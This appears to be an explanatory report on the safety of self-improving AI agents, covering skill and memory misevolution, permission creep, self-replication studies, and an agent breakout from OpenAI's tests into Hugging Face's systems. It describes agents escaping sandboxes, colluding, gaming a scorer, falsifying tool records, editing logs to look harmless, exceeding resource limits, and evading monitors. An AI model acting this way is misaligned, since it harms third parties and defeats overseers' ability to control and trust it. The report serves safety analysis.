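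Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session and 15 caused harm there. EvoSkill caused harm on 25% to 31% of the final tasks with every agent, while SkillOpt caused none because the agents either did not retrieve its unsafe skills or did not follow them to a harmful result. All combinations used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so other models could behave differently. Model judges scored the results, and the independent judge agreed with the majority of human raters on about 94% of a sample of 450 runs.

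Mao and colleagues call this *skill misevolution*, but the term is broader than Shao and colleagues' definition of misevolution because an attacker supplies the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience reduced safety, because the two experiments used different requests. After the learning phase, Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues gave theirs harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request, but rarely makes it cause harm when nobody has asked. An agent seems to need an unsafe example before it regularly causes harm unasked.

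### Optimising the workflow

The AFlow system searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on programming exercises with Qwen2.5-72B. The initial workflow generated one answer, while the best workflow AFlow found generated three and had the model choose among them. This raised accuracy on the exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

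The voting step can work against refusals even though nothing in it mentions harmful requests, because the selector tends to prefer detailed answers and a refusal has little detail. In one case, the selector chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

If each of three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of the time. A selector that chose any available program over a refusal would therefore refuse at about that rate, which is close to the measured 5.6%. In practice, a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so other changes in the workflow may also have contributed to the low refusal rate.

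### Why some losses are gradual and others sudden

Each retraining step changes the weights slightly. Shao and colleagues tested two Absolute-Zero models every ten steps over 200 steps and saw a clear downward trend in safe answers as training continued.

Memory can also drift gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes one form of drift to repeated summarising, which loses some detail each time. The alert agent might first note that an expired certificate looked like a database fault during one migration. A later summary might shorten this to "web shop errors are often certificate faults", and another might turn it into a rule. Each summary changes little, but the final rule omits the condition that made it true. The paper proposes measuring this drift by calculating the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and a trusted record.

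A single experience can also change an agent abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten fixed questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent's habit of giving refunds to earn good ratings began between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. The size of the collapse is uncertain because each changed answer moves the score by ten points, but the logs are fairly convincing evidence of the cause.

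A training step changes a model's behaviour only slightly, whereas a written lesson can take full effect on the next decision once the agent retrieves it. A new workflow step also applies immediately to every later task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose sharply soon after agents began storing experience, then levelled off. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

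Mao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two of their combinations. The first three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. These two combinations may be unusually vulnerable, because the initial 16.0% is much higher than the 1.5% average for harmless experience.

### How much the repairs recover

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each part of the agent. They trained the 7B Base model further on 1,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the safe answer in each pair. The model regained 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost on HarmBench, but the repair required outside data and human supervision, which self-training was supposed to avoid.

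For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat its records as references and make its own decisions. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the earlier loss, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Its coding score stayed at 60%. In the cases with misleading ratings, the same approach reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

For the workflow repair, the researchers instructed the voting step to avoid harmful answers. Refusals rose only from 5.6% to 13.1%, and attack success remained at 77.5%. The researchers could write this instruction only after finding which step was causing the problem. For tools that an agent builds, they suggest scanning the code before saving it and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

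*MemEvoBench* (2026), which exposes agents to misleading memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback over several rounds, also reports that fixed safety prompts are an insufficient defence.

Another option is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when the memory included examples of harmful tasks the agent had completed. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A company would notice this drop sooner than the safety benefit.

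Mao and colleagues' fix, SafeEvolve, uses a model to inspect each new skill, then deletes or narrows any unsafe parts. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve weighs each candidate's usefulness against its risk. It also retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. The table gives results for the three harmless tasks at the end of each sequence, averaged over two learning methods on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

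| Version | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Same controls, with usefulness signals only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

Surprisingly, the version in the last row had no safety information, yet it removed most of the harm and completed far more tasks. Much of SafeEvolve's benefit may therefore come from keeping a tidier skill library. The safety checks lowered harm further, but with them the agents completed considerably fewer tasks. None of these versions did much about openly malicious requests during the learning phase, and the agents still carried out at least 66% of them.

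Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. Deleting a bad memory may leave behind a rule or skill that the agent derived from it. It may be easier to block a bad update with an acceptance test than to repair the agent afterwards.

### Newer models and fair comparisons

Many of the models in these experiments are now old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied misevolution again in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report whose models include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that agents still exploited ratings and reused unsafe tools, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The two papers share several authors, so this is not a fully independent replication. More reassuringly, Liu and colleagues also report that agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network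 for AI agents, may not have become less safe.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The researchers let one copy of each assistant update its instructions, memory or tools, kept another copy fixed, and compared the two on later tasks. Every task had a safe solution.

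The learning agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and the fixed agents failed none. This contrast greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed agent would pass and the learning agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests they tried, which is a better comparison, the learning agents failed 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435) and the fixed agents failed 24% (833). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the fixed agent failed in 242. Even these figures come from a search for failures, so they do not estimate how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use. Another limitation is that Kimi K2.5 judged all the answers, including its own.

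Despite those limits, SEABench is the best evidence that the problem persists in current models. It also suggests that the choice of model matters, since Kimi failed 60.8% of the time on the final tests and Luna 30.0%. Changes to tools and skills led to more failures than changes to instructions or memory. For example, one agent took a tool that hid private details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request.

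Learning agents may also behave unsafely more often because they get further with their tasks. In SEABench, they completed 47.2% of the final tasks, while the fixed agents completed 35.7%. An assistant has to be able to send emails before it can leak anything in one. The household agents that learned to format commands are a clear example. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare a learning agent with a fixed agent of equal ability, perhaps one with a better model or instructions written by an engineer.

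Greater ability cannot explain all of the results, though. Qwen3-Coder could already refuse a malware request without SE-Agent's notes, and Gemini could already send a gunshot victim to hospital without a new skill. In SEABench, Kimi's task completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points after it changed its tools and skills, yet the changes still caused safety failures.

The alert agent will rarely be asked for malware, so a fall in that refusal rate matters less for it than for a general coding assistant. The failures on ordinary tasks are more relevant. In SEABench, some agents treated a past need for speed as permission to skip confirmation. An alert agent that is allowed to restart servers could learn to do the same from an outage in which an engineer praised it for acting quickly.

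## How an agent extends its reach: tools, permissions, helper agents and copies

If the alert agent learns to skip confirmation, the damage depends on what it can reach. With read-only access it can misreport a fault, but with permission to restart servers it can take the web shop offline. An agent can extend its reach by adding tools, collecting permissions, starting helper agents, copying itself, or obtaining computing power. None of this requires learning, so the problem also arises with agents that never improve themselves.

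### New tools and third-party skills

A new tool can save an agent work or give it access to a new source of information. In the simulated spreadsheet job that Wei and colleagues describe, self-built tools cut tool calls in the first task from 13 to 3. The alert agent's connector to the payment provider gives the agent evidence it could not otherwise see.

New code often runs with the agent's access, so a flaw or hidden function in the code can use that access too. The danger is greater when a stranger wrote the code. In Shao and colleagues' test with GitHub projects, agents seldom refused malicious code when nobody asked for a safety check. A bad skill can also harm people who had no part in adding it, as the password-leaking Git hook did in Mao and colleagues' benchmark.

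Third-party tools are also becoming more powerful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 finance-related tool servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published servers increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute used public listings without verifying the publishers' claims, so the trend reflects what publishers offer and doesn't measure how much of it is unsafe.

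Checking that a tool fits the agent's other software gives little protection, since, as Wei and colleagues point out, a tool with a matching interface may still be unsafe. It could summarise spreadsheets correctly and also send copies to an outside address. A sandbox gives stronger protection because it can block the tool's network access and let it open only the files for its task, so the tool cannot send those files anywhere. The team can also approve one specific version of a tool, so that any later change by its author needs another review.

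### Why a new capability must not confer authority

Suppose the alert agent writes itself a tool for restarting servers. It now has a new capability, but someone else should still decide whether it may use it. If $C$ is the set of operations the agent can attempt and $A$ is the set its operator permits, the agent should be able to carry out only the operations in both sets:

$$\text{reach} = C \cap A$$

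Writing the tool adds restarts to $C$. As long as $A$ stays the same, the cloud platform rejects the restart command. This safeguard works only if the agent cannot edit $A$, which is why *Agent libOS* keeps permissions separate.

The same rule applies to stored text. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from *activation authority*, which is permission for the stored material to influence a later decision or action. If the alert agent saves a vendor's manual that recommends a restart after certain errors, it can use the manual to help with the diagnosis but not as authorization for the restart.

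The rule does not prevent every harm, because a new tool can combine old permissions in a harmful way. For example, the alert agent might have permission to read logs containing customers' email addresses and to look up error messages on the web. If it writes a tool that pastes whole log lines into a search engine, it leaks the addresses without gaining any new permission. Someone therefore has to review the existing permissions whenever the agent's tools change.

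### Permissions that accumulate

Permissions usually build up for good reasons. An engineer gives the alert agent access to payment records during one outage and lets it restart a web server during another. Each grant saves time, and nobody has a pressing reason to withdraw it afterwards. A year later, an attacker who hides a malicious instruction in a log can exploit all of these permissions together.

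The number of possible combinations of permissions grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with 4 permissions has 6 pairs that someone should check for potential harm, while an agent with 12 has 66. Permissions that expire, like the single-operation grants to Microsoft's agent, limit how many an agent holds at once.

An agent can also gain access that nobody granted. If an engineer has left a password in a log, the alert agent can sign in with it, and the service will probably treat the agent as a legitimate user. Short-lived passwords and a network that blocks connections to unapproved services still work even if the agent ignores an instruction not to use passwords it finds.

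### Helper agents and the arithmetic of delegation

Helper agents let one request cover more ground in the same time. One helper can search the payment logs while another looks through recent software releases. The numbers get out of hand quickly if helpers can start helpers of their own. When each agent may start 4 others and the chain may go three levels deep, one request can produce

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 = 85 \text{ agents.}$$

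If each agent starts $b$ helpers and there are $d$ levels of helpers, the total number of agents, including the first, is $(b^{d+1}-1)/(b-1)$. Four helpers per agent and three levels give 85 agents. Adding a fifth helper per agent raises the total to 156, while adding a fourth level instead raises it to 341.

If each of the 85 agents uses $2 of computing, the request costs $170, and a spending cap of $2 per agent would not prevent this. The company needs one budget for the whole request, shared by all the helpers, and a limit on the total number of helpers.

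The logs grow at the same rate. At 40 steps per agent, an engineer who wants to know why a server restarted has to search 3,400 entries across 85 records. The records are of little use unless each one also shows which agent started which.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace as well, because 64 of the 85 agents are three handovers away from the person who made the request. Suppose that person wrote "do not restart anything", and that each handover has a 5% chance of losing the instruction. On average, about 11 of the 85 agents would then be working without it. If the platform gives each helper no more authority than its parent had,

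$$A_{\text{helper}} \subseteq A_{\text{parent}},$$

and the first agent had no permission to restart servers, the lost instruction does not matter. None of the 85 agents can restart anything.

### Copies and computing power

Cloud services routinely add copies of a program when traffic rises, and an agent that manages its own service can do the same. Extra copies let it handle more requests and keep the service running if one copy fails. They also cost money and can take computing capacity from other programs. A copy outside the operator's control is a more serious danger, because switching off the original would no longer stop the agent.

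A quota on copies and computing power prevents the everyday version of this problem. Preventing the serious version mainly requires denying the agent access to the model's weights and to outside computers. Agents that run on commercial models already lack access to the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) measures the skills an agent needs to copy itself, using simplified tasks such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping it running.

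RepliBench tests each skill separately, but a real attempt would require all of them in succession. If the stages were independent, an agent that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would pass all four only 13% of the time.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into another computer in a laboratory network and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

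| Model | Released | Model it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

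The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Therefore, only the Qwen3.6-27B result in the table shows self-replication. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In a separate demonstration, it spread through three more machines in under three hours without human help after the first instruction.

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one known type of weakness and no defences, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. Refusals also matter more than the table shows, because GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs and so produced a working copy in only 15% of all attempts. Still, the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is too large to be due to chance.

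The October review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. This rating rests on RepliBench and one other study from 2025, in which an agent already had access to the target machine. Air and colleagues' results make autonomous replication look more plausible than the rating suggests, but they do not contradict the review's main point that nobody has shown an agent replicating for long while facing realistic obstacles, such as paying for computers and avoiding detection.

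### Whether agents copy themselves unprompted

An agent that can copy itself when instructed may never try to do so on its own. The Trends Report, which covers models up to October 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied a more ordinary form of copying. They put 21 models in charge of an online service and told them to keep its load at a healthy level, without mentioning copies. Adding copies of the service was a sensible solution, so they measured how many each model added. More than half the models added more copies than needed in at least some scenarios.

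Success rates did not show this difference, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both solved the problem in all ten trials. The Claude model added two copies each time, while the Qwen model added an average of 6.6 and made more than necessary in every trial.

Instructions that forbade the use of cluster resources worked for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding copies, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off still added them in 90% of trials. A quota set by the platform would have stopped both models.

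In a second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service. Claude Sonnet 4 now created too many copies in 90% of trials. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a response to a threat to the agent's survival, but the agent was instructed to keep the service continuously available, so it may simply have followed that instruction too zealously. The figures for this scenario are also less reliable. For example, the paper reports that Qwen2.5-72B created copies in 80% of trials but gives its total number of copies as zero.

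These agents added copies within a system they had been given to manage, which is very different from escaping to someone else's computer. The results are better evidence that agents use too many resources when a task is under pressure than that they try to preserve themselves.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this service to leave messages for one another and then found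 flaws in it that gave them access to the internet.

OpenAI let METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, examine what the agents had done. The safety organisation Redwood Research helped. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

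Many of the agents could not pass their test honestly. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could deceive it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

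The agents also divided the work among themselves. While it was active, one coordinating agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of their tasks to others. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. This resembled the delegation tree described above, except that nobody had set its depth or budget, and no person had made the first request.

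One agent also accepted authorization from another agent that had no authority to give it. The first agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized, and paused. When the other agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorization and continued. Some agents instead noted that the activity was unethical and left the board.

### Late detection and the damage

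OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Agents first left messages for one another in May, during training, and late that month an OpenAI team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who later handled the security response did not know how significant these signs were. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the run continued until the package service failed on 4 July, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

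Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, while investigating an alert about its own systems. It later found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that kind of monitoring was not running on these tests.

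The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers and obtained internal data and credentials. The damage to users appears to have been small. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmark, according to a later Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). However, some private test data ended up in a public dataset.

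The agents also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI (2026) reports that they used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one of these accounts to relay traffic and another to store data. Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a research cluster, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

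The investigation shows that logs become harder to use when there are large numbers of agents. Hugging Face needed AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI to study some 1,300 transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the falsifications the researchers saw were small tests.

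### What caused it

OpenAI attributes the incident to missing safeguards and four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Persistent self-improvement was not the cause, since none of these factors requires an agent to make lasting changes to itself. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the incident as one in which self-evolution was not the failure mechanism.

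The message board worked somewhat like a shared memory, since later agents could build on what earlier ones had found. Rebuilding the package service had already erased one board, but the agents soon made another. The agents' readiness to cheat came at least partly from the model. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating in a run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI did this training before the tests, so it isn't an example of an agent retraining itself.

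The incident is therefore strong evidence that an agent can expand its reach without improving itself. It also makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) out of date. In February, the report judged that current systems could not robustly combine the abilities needed for loss of control over long periods in real environments. Five months later, agents combined several of these abilities for days across the systems of more than one company. The group grew as OpenAI launched more agents and these found the board, not through agents copying themselves.

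The incident also does not show how often a commercial agent would do something similar. The task called for breaking into software, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In later tests, using the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and harness made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, so the underlying behaviour is not unique to this test.

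## Why a changing agent is harder to oversee

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not rewriting themselves, so OpenAI could test its models afterwards and measure how often they behaved this way. If an agent changes itself several times a day, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist when an investigation begins. Tests and monitors can also go out of date as the agent changes.

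### Test results for an earlier version

A safety test examines one version of an agent. Some checks finish in minutes, but a test in which the agent performs long tasks and people read the records can take days. Suppose the alert agent commits 4 persistent updates a day and its safety test takes 5 days. When the results arrive, 4 × 5 = 20 updates are live and untested. Even if the next test starts immediately, just before it finishes the latest results apply to a version that is 10 days and 40 updates old.

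Most of those updates may be harmless notes about certificates. But in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, the agent's safety collapsed after round 60, and a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

Testing each update separately would also miss problems that arise only when updates are combined, and 20 updates form 190 pairs. The agent might have one note to restart any server with a full queue and another to treat slow payments as a sign of a full queue. Each is reasonable alone, but together they make the agent restart the payment server whenever payments are slow.

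Testing can also change an agent that learns. If the team tests the live agent, the agent may save lessons from the test cases and do better next time only because it remembers them. Testing a copy with its memory frozen avoids this, but doesn't show the team what the agent would have learned next.

Fixed tests become outdated even when the agent does not change itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment can look realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so an imperfect test can be good enough to compare two models.

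In a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor recommends that risk assessments forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". For an agent that changes four times a day, the forecast would have to cover the updates expected before the next assessment's results.

### Monitors fitted to past behaviour

Teams tune monitors on behaviour they have already seen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to catch models cheating on its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as a minimum because the monitor may miss other kinds of cheating.

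An update can cause a monitor like this to fail in two ways. If the alert agent learns to run 200 short log searches instead of 5 long ones, the monitor may flag harmless work. If the agent builds a tool that restarts a server as part of a longer routine, a monitor that looks for separate restart commands may miss the restart.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. If the agent takes 50,000 harmless actions a day, the monitor flags 500 of them. At 5 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 42 hours, a full day's work for five people. If the agent also takes 5 harmful actions that day and the monitor catches 4, reviewers find one real problem in every 126 alerts.

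If a new way of searching logs pushes the false-alarm rate to 3%, the daily review takes 125 hours. The team will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which also lets more real problems through. Companies can reduce the load by having other models filter the alerts first, but those filters may also need retuning after an update.

### Causes hidden in stored lessons

Suppose an engineer praises the alert agent in March for restarting a payment server quickly during an outage. The agent saves a note that speed matters more than confirmation when payments fail. In April it merges this note with others into a skill for dealing with slow services. In June it follows the skill and restarts a database in the middle of a backup. The June log shows the agent following its own procedure correctly but contains nothing about the events in March that led to that procedure.

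Chen and colleagues describe this as past events becoming future causes. They recommend identifying the step at which information took on a new role, which here was when one engineer's approval during one outage became a general rule.

They also point out that showing a repair worked takes more evidence than showing an attack did. One successful attack path shows that a bad lesson can cause harm, but to show that the lesson is gone, the team has to check every place where it might still influence the agent, including the April skill.

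If the team has saved every version, it can use binary search to look for the faulty update. It tests the version midway between March and June, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. At 4 updates a day, 90 days produce 360 updates, so the search takes at most nine steps. But if the fault appears in only one run in twenty, the team must run each version it tests 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault in a faulty version, which brings the search to about 530 runs. The method also works only if a single update caused the fault and the old versions can still run with the tools and data they had at the time.

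Late detection adds to the problem. In the incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, developers and testers took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect the unwanted behaviour, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. A month's delay would add 120 updates to the alert agent's history.

An agent can also interfere with the evidence. In one of these incidents, during a test by AISI, an agent put malicious code into a software project and, after someone noticed, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot edit. Taylor recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. For a self-improving agent, this means saving its memory, tools and workflow at each step, along with its actions.

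### Oversight of coding agents inside AI companies

Oversight can also weaken even when every part of it works as designed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in how AI companies supervise the agents that write their internal code. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, built a model of a typical company from public documents. They examined it with three methods from systems safety, the study of how harm arises from the interaction of people and machines.

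| Method | What the researchers asked | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published safety plans leave anything out? | The plans name someone who can approve early internal use of a model, but nobody who can withdraw it |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could a control fail to keep the system safe? | A command to stop the agent could come after the harm |
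| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could normal variation weaken the controls without any failure? | Permission exceptions build up while staff remove monitoring rules that seem unnecessary |

STECA found about 50 gaps and open questions. For example, the public documents do not identify who maintains access rules or who can pause a model. A company may well have assigned these jobs without publishing it, so these omissions are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor control.

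The delays in review are better documented because the companies reported them themselves. OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that review came about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, automated monitors filtered the records, and people then reviewed around thirty summaries a week. A monitor's warning could therefore arrive after a colleague had accepted the agent's code.

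Thirty minutes is quick for reviewing a long coding session, but an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day, like the one in the earlier example, would take about 1,040 more before the review could be used to stop it. The delay matters little if people will read the agent's code before using it. If the agent can restart servers, the monitor has to check a restart command before it runs.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how the agent's behaviour changes overnight when the company installs a new model, while the monitor is still tuned to the previous one. This mismatch could be larger if staff get the new model before testing is complete.

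When the company makes the change, everyone knows the date and can schedule a check of the monitor. A self-improving agent creates smaller gaps of the same kind, possibly when nobody has planned a check.

The FRAM findings are less certain. The method is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how companies intend to work. They also used a language model to suggest some of the patterns, and present the results as candidates for companies to check against internal data. FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so an agent that deliberately evaded its monitor would pose a further problem that the analysis doesn't cover.

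### Explanations and tests written by the agent

One candidate pattern arises in code review, where an agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

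The same could happen when an agent proposes a change to itself. Suppose the alert agent proposes skipping its database checks for the web shop and writes that they found nothing in the last 30 alerts. The statement is true and skipping the checks would save time, but the explanation leads the reviewer to think about wasted time. A reviewer who saw only the proposed change would be more likely to ask how the agent would detect the next database failure. Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how strong this effect is, but a company could test it by showing some reviewers the change first and the explanation later.

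Over months, the agent also builds up code, tests and documentation that it reads as background for later tasks and that people use to judge what is normal. If the agent consistently misses a certain kind of error, the tests meant to catch it may come to miss it too.

This can reward the wrong agent. Suppose the company tests its alert agent on 200 past faults and uses the agent's own earlier diagnoses as the correct answers. If 10 of those diagnoses were wrong, an agent that identifies every cause correctly scores 95%, while an agent that repeats the old mistakes scores 100%. An acceptance test that relied on this score would reject the more accurate agent. To avoid this, the company needs some test cases whose causes engineers have established independently and which the agent cannot edit.

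Several of these weaknesses could develop together. The same company policies shape the agent's instructions, the rules for code review and the monitor's alert thresholds. If staff are all under pressure to work faster, they may loosen all three at once, so that controls meant to back each other up start missing the same problems.

### More capable models are harder to monitor

Some of the difficulty would exist even if agents did not change themselves. Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might not remain possible. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence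 what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported that existing oversight techniques still largely worked but depended on properties that future models might not have. It described more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, models might learn to reason without writing anything down, or to recognise tests. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how likely some of these changes were, and about whether watching a model's actions would be enough if its reasoning became unreadable.

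Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. In 96% of runs in another test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

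AISI also told models to leave a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 succeeded undetected in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused 64% of the runs, so it succeeded undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

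OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable, though it describes its measurements as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

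### Which difficulties come from self-change

AISI tested these models before release, so its results describe more capable models, not agents that learned during use. The table separates the two sources of difficulty by comparing each with a fixed agent that uses today's model.

| Difficulty | Fixed agent with a more capable model | Self-improving agent with today's model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model does not write down | Probably increases | No direct effect unless the agent retrains its model |
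| Recognising tests | Probably increases | May increase if the agent stores lessons from tests |
| Outdated tests and monitors | After each release by the developer | After any persistent update |
| Causes in old events | Limited to training and the current run | May include a lesson from months earlier |
| Agent-written tests as the standard | Possible if people adopt the agent's work | Also possible within the agent's own acceptance test |

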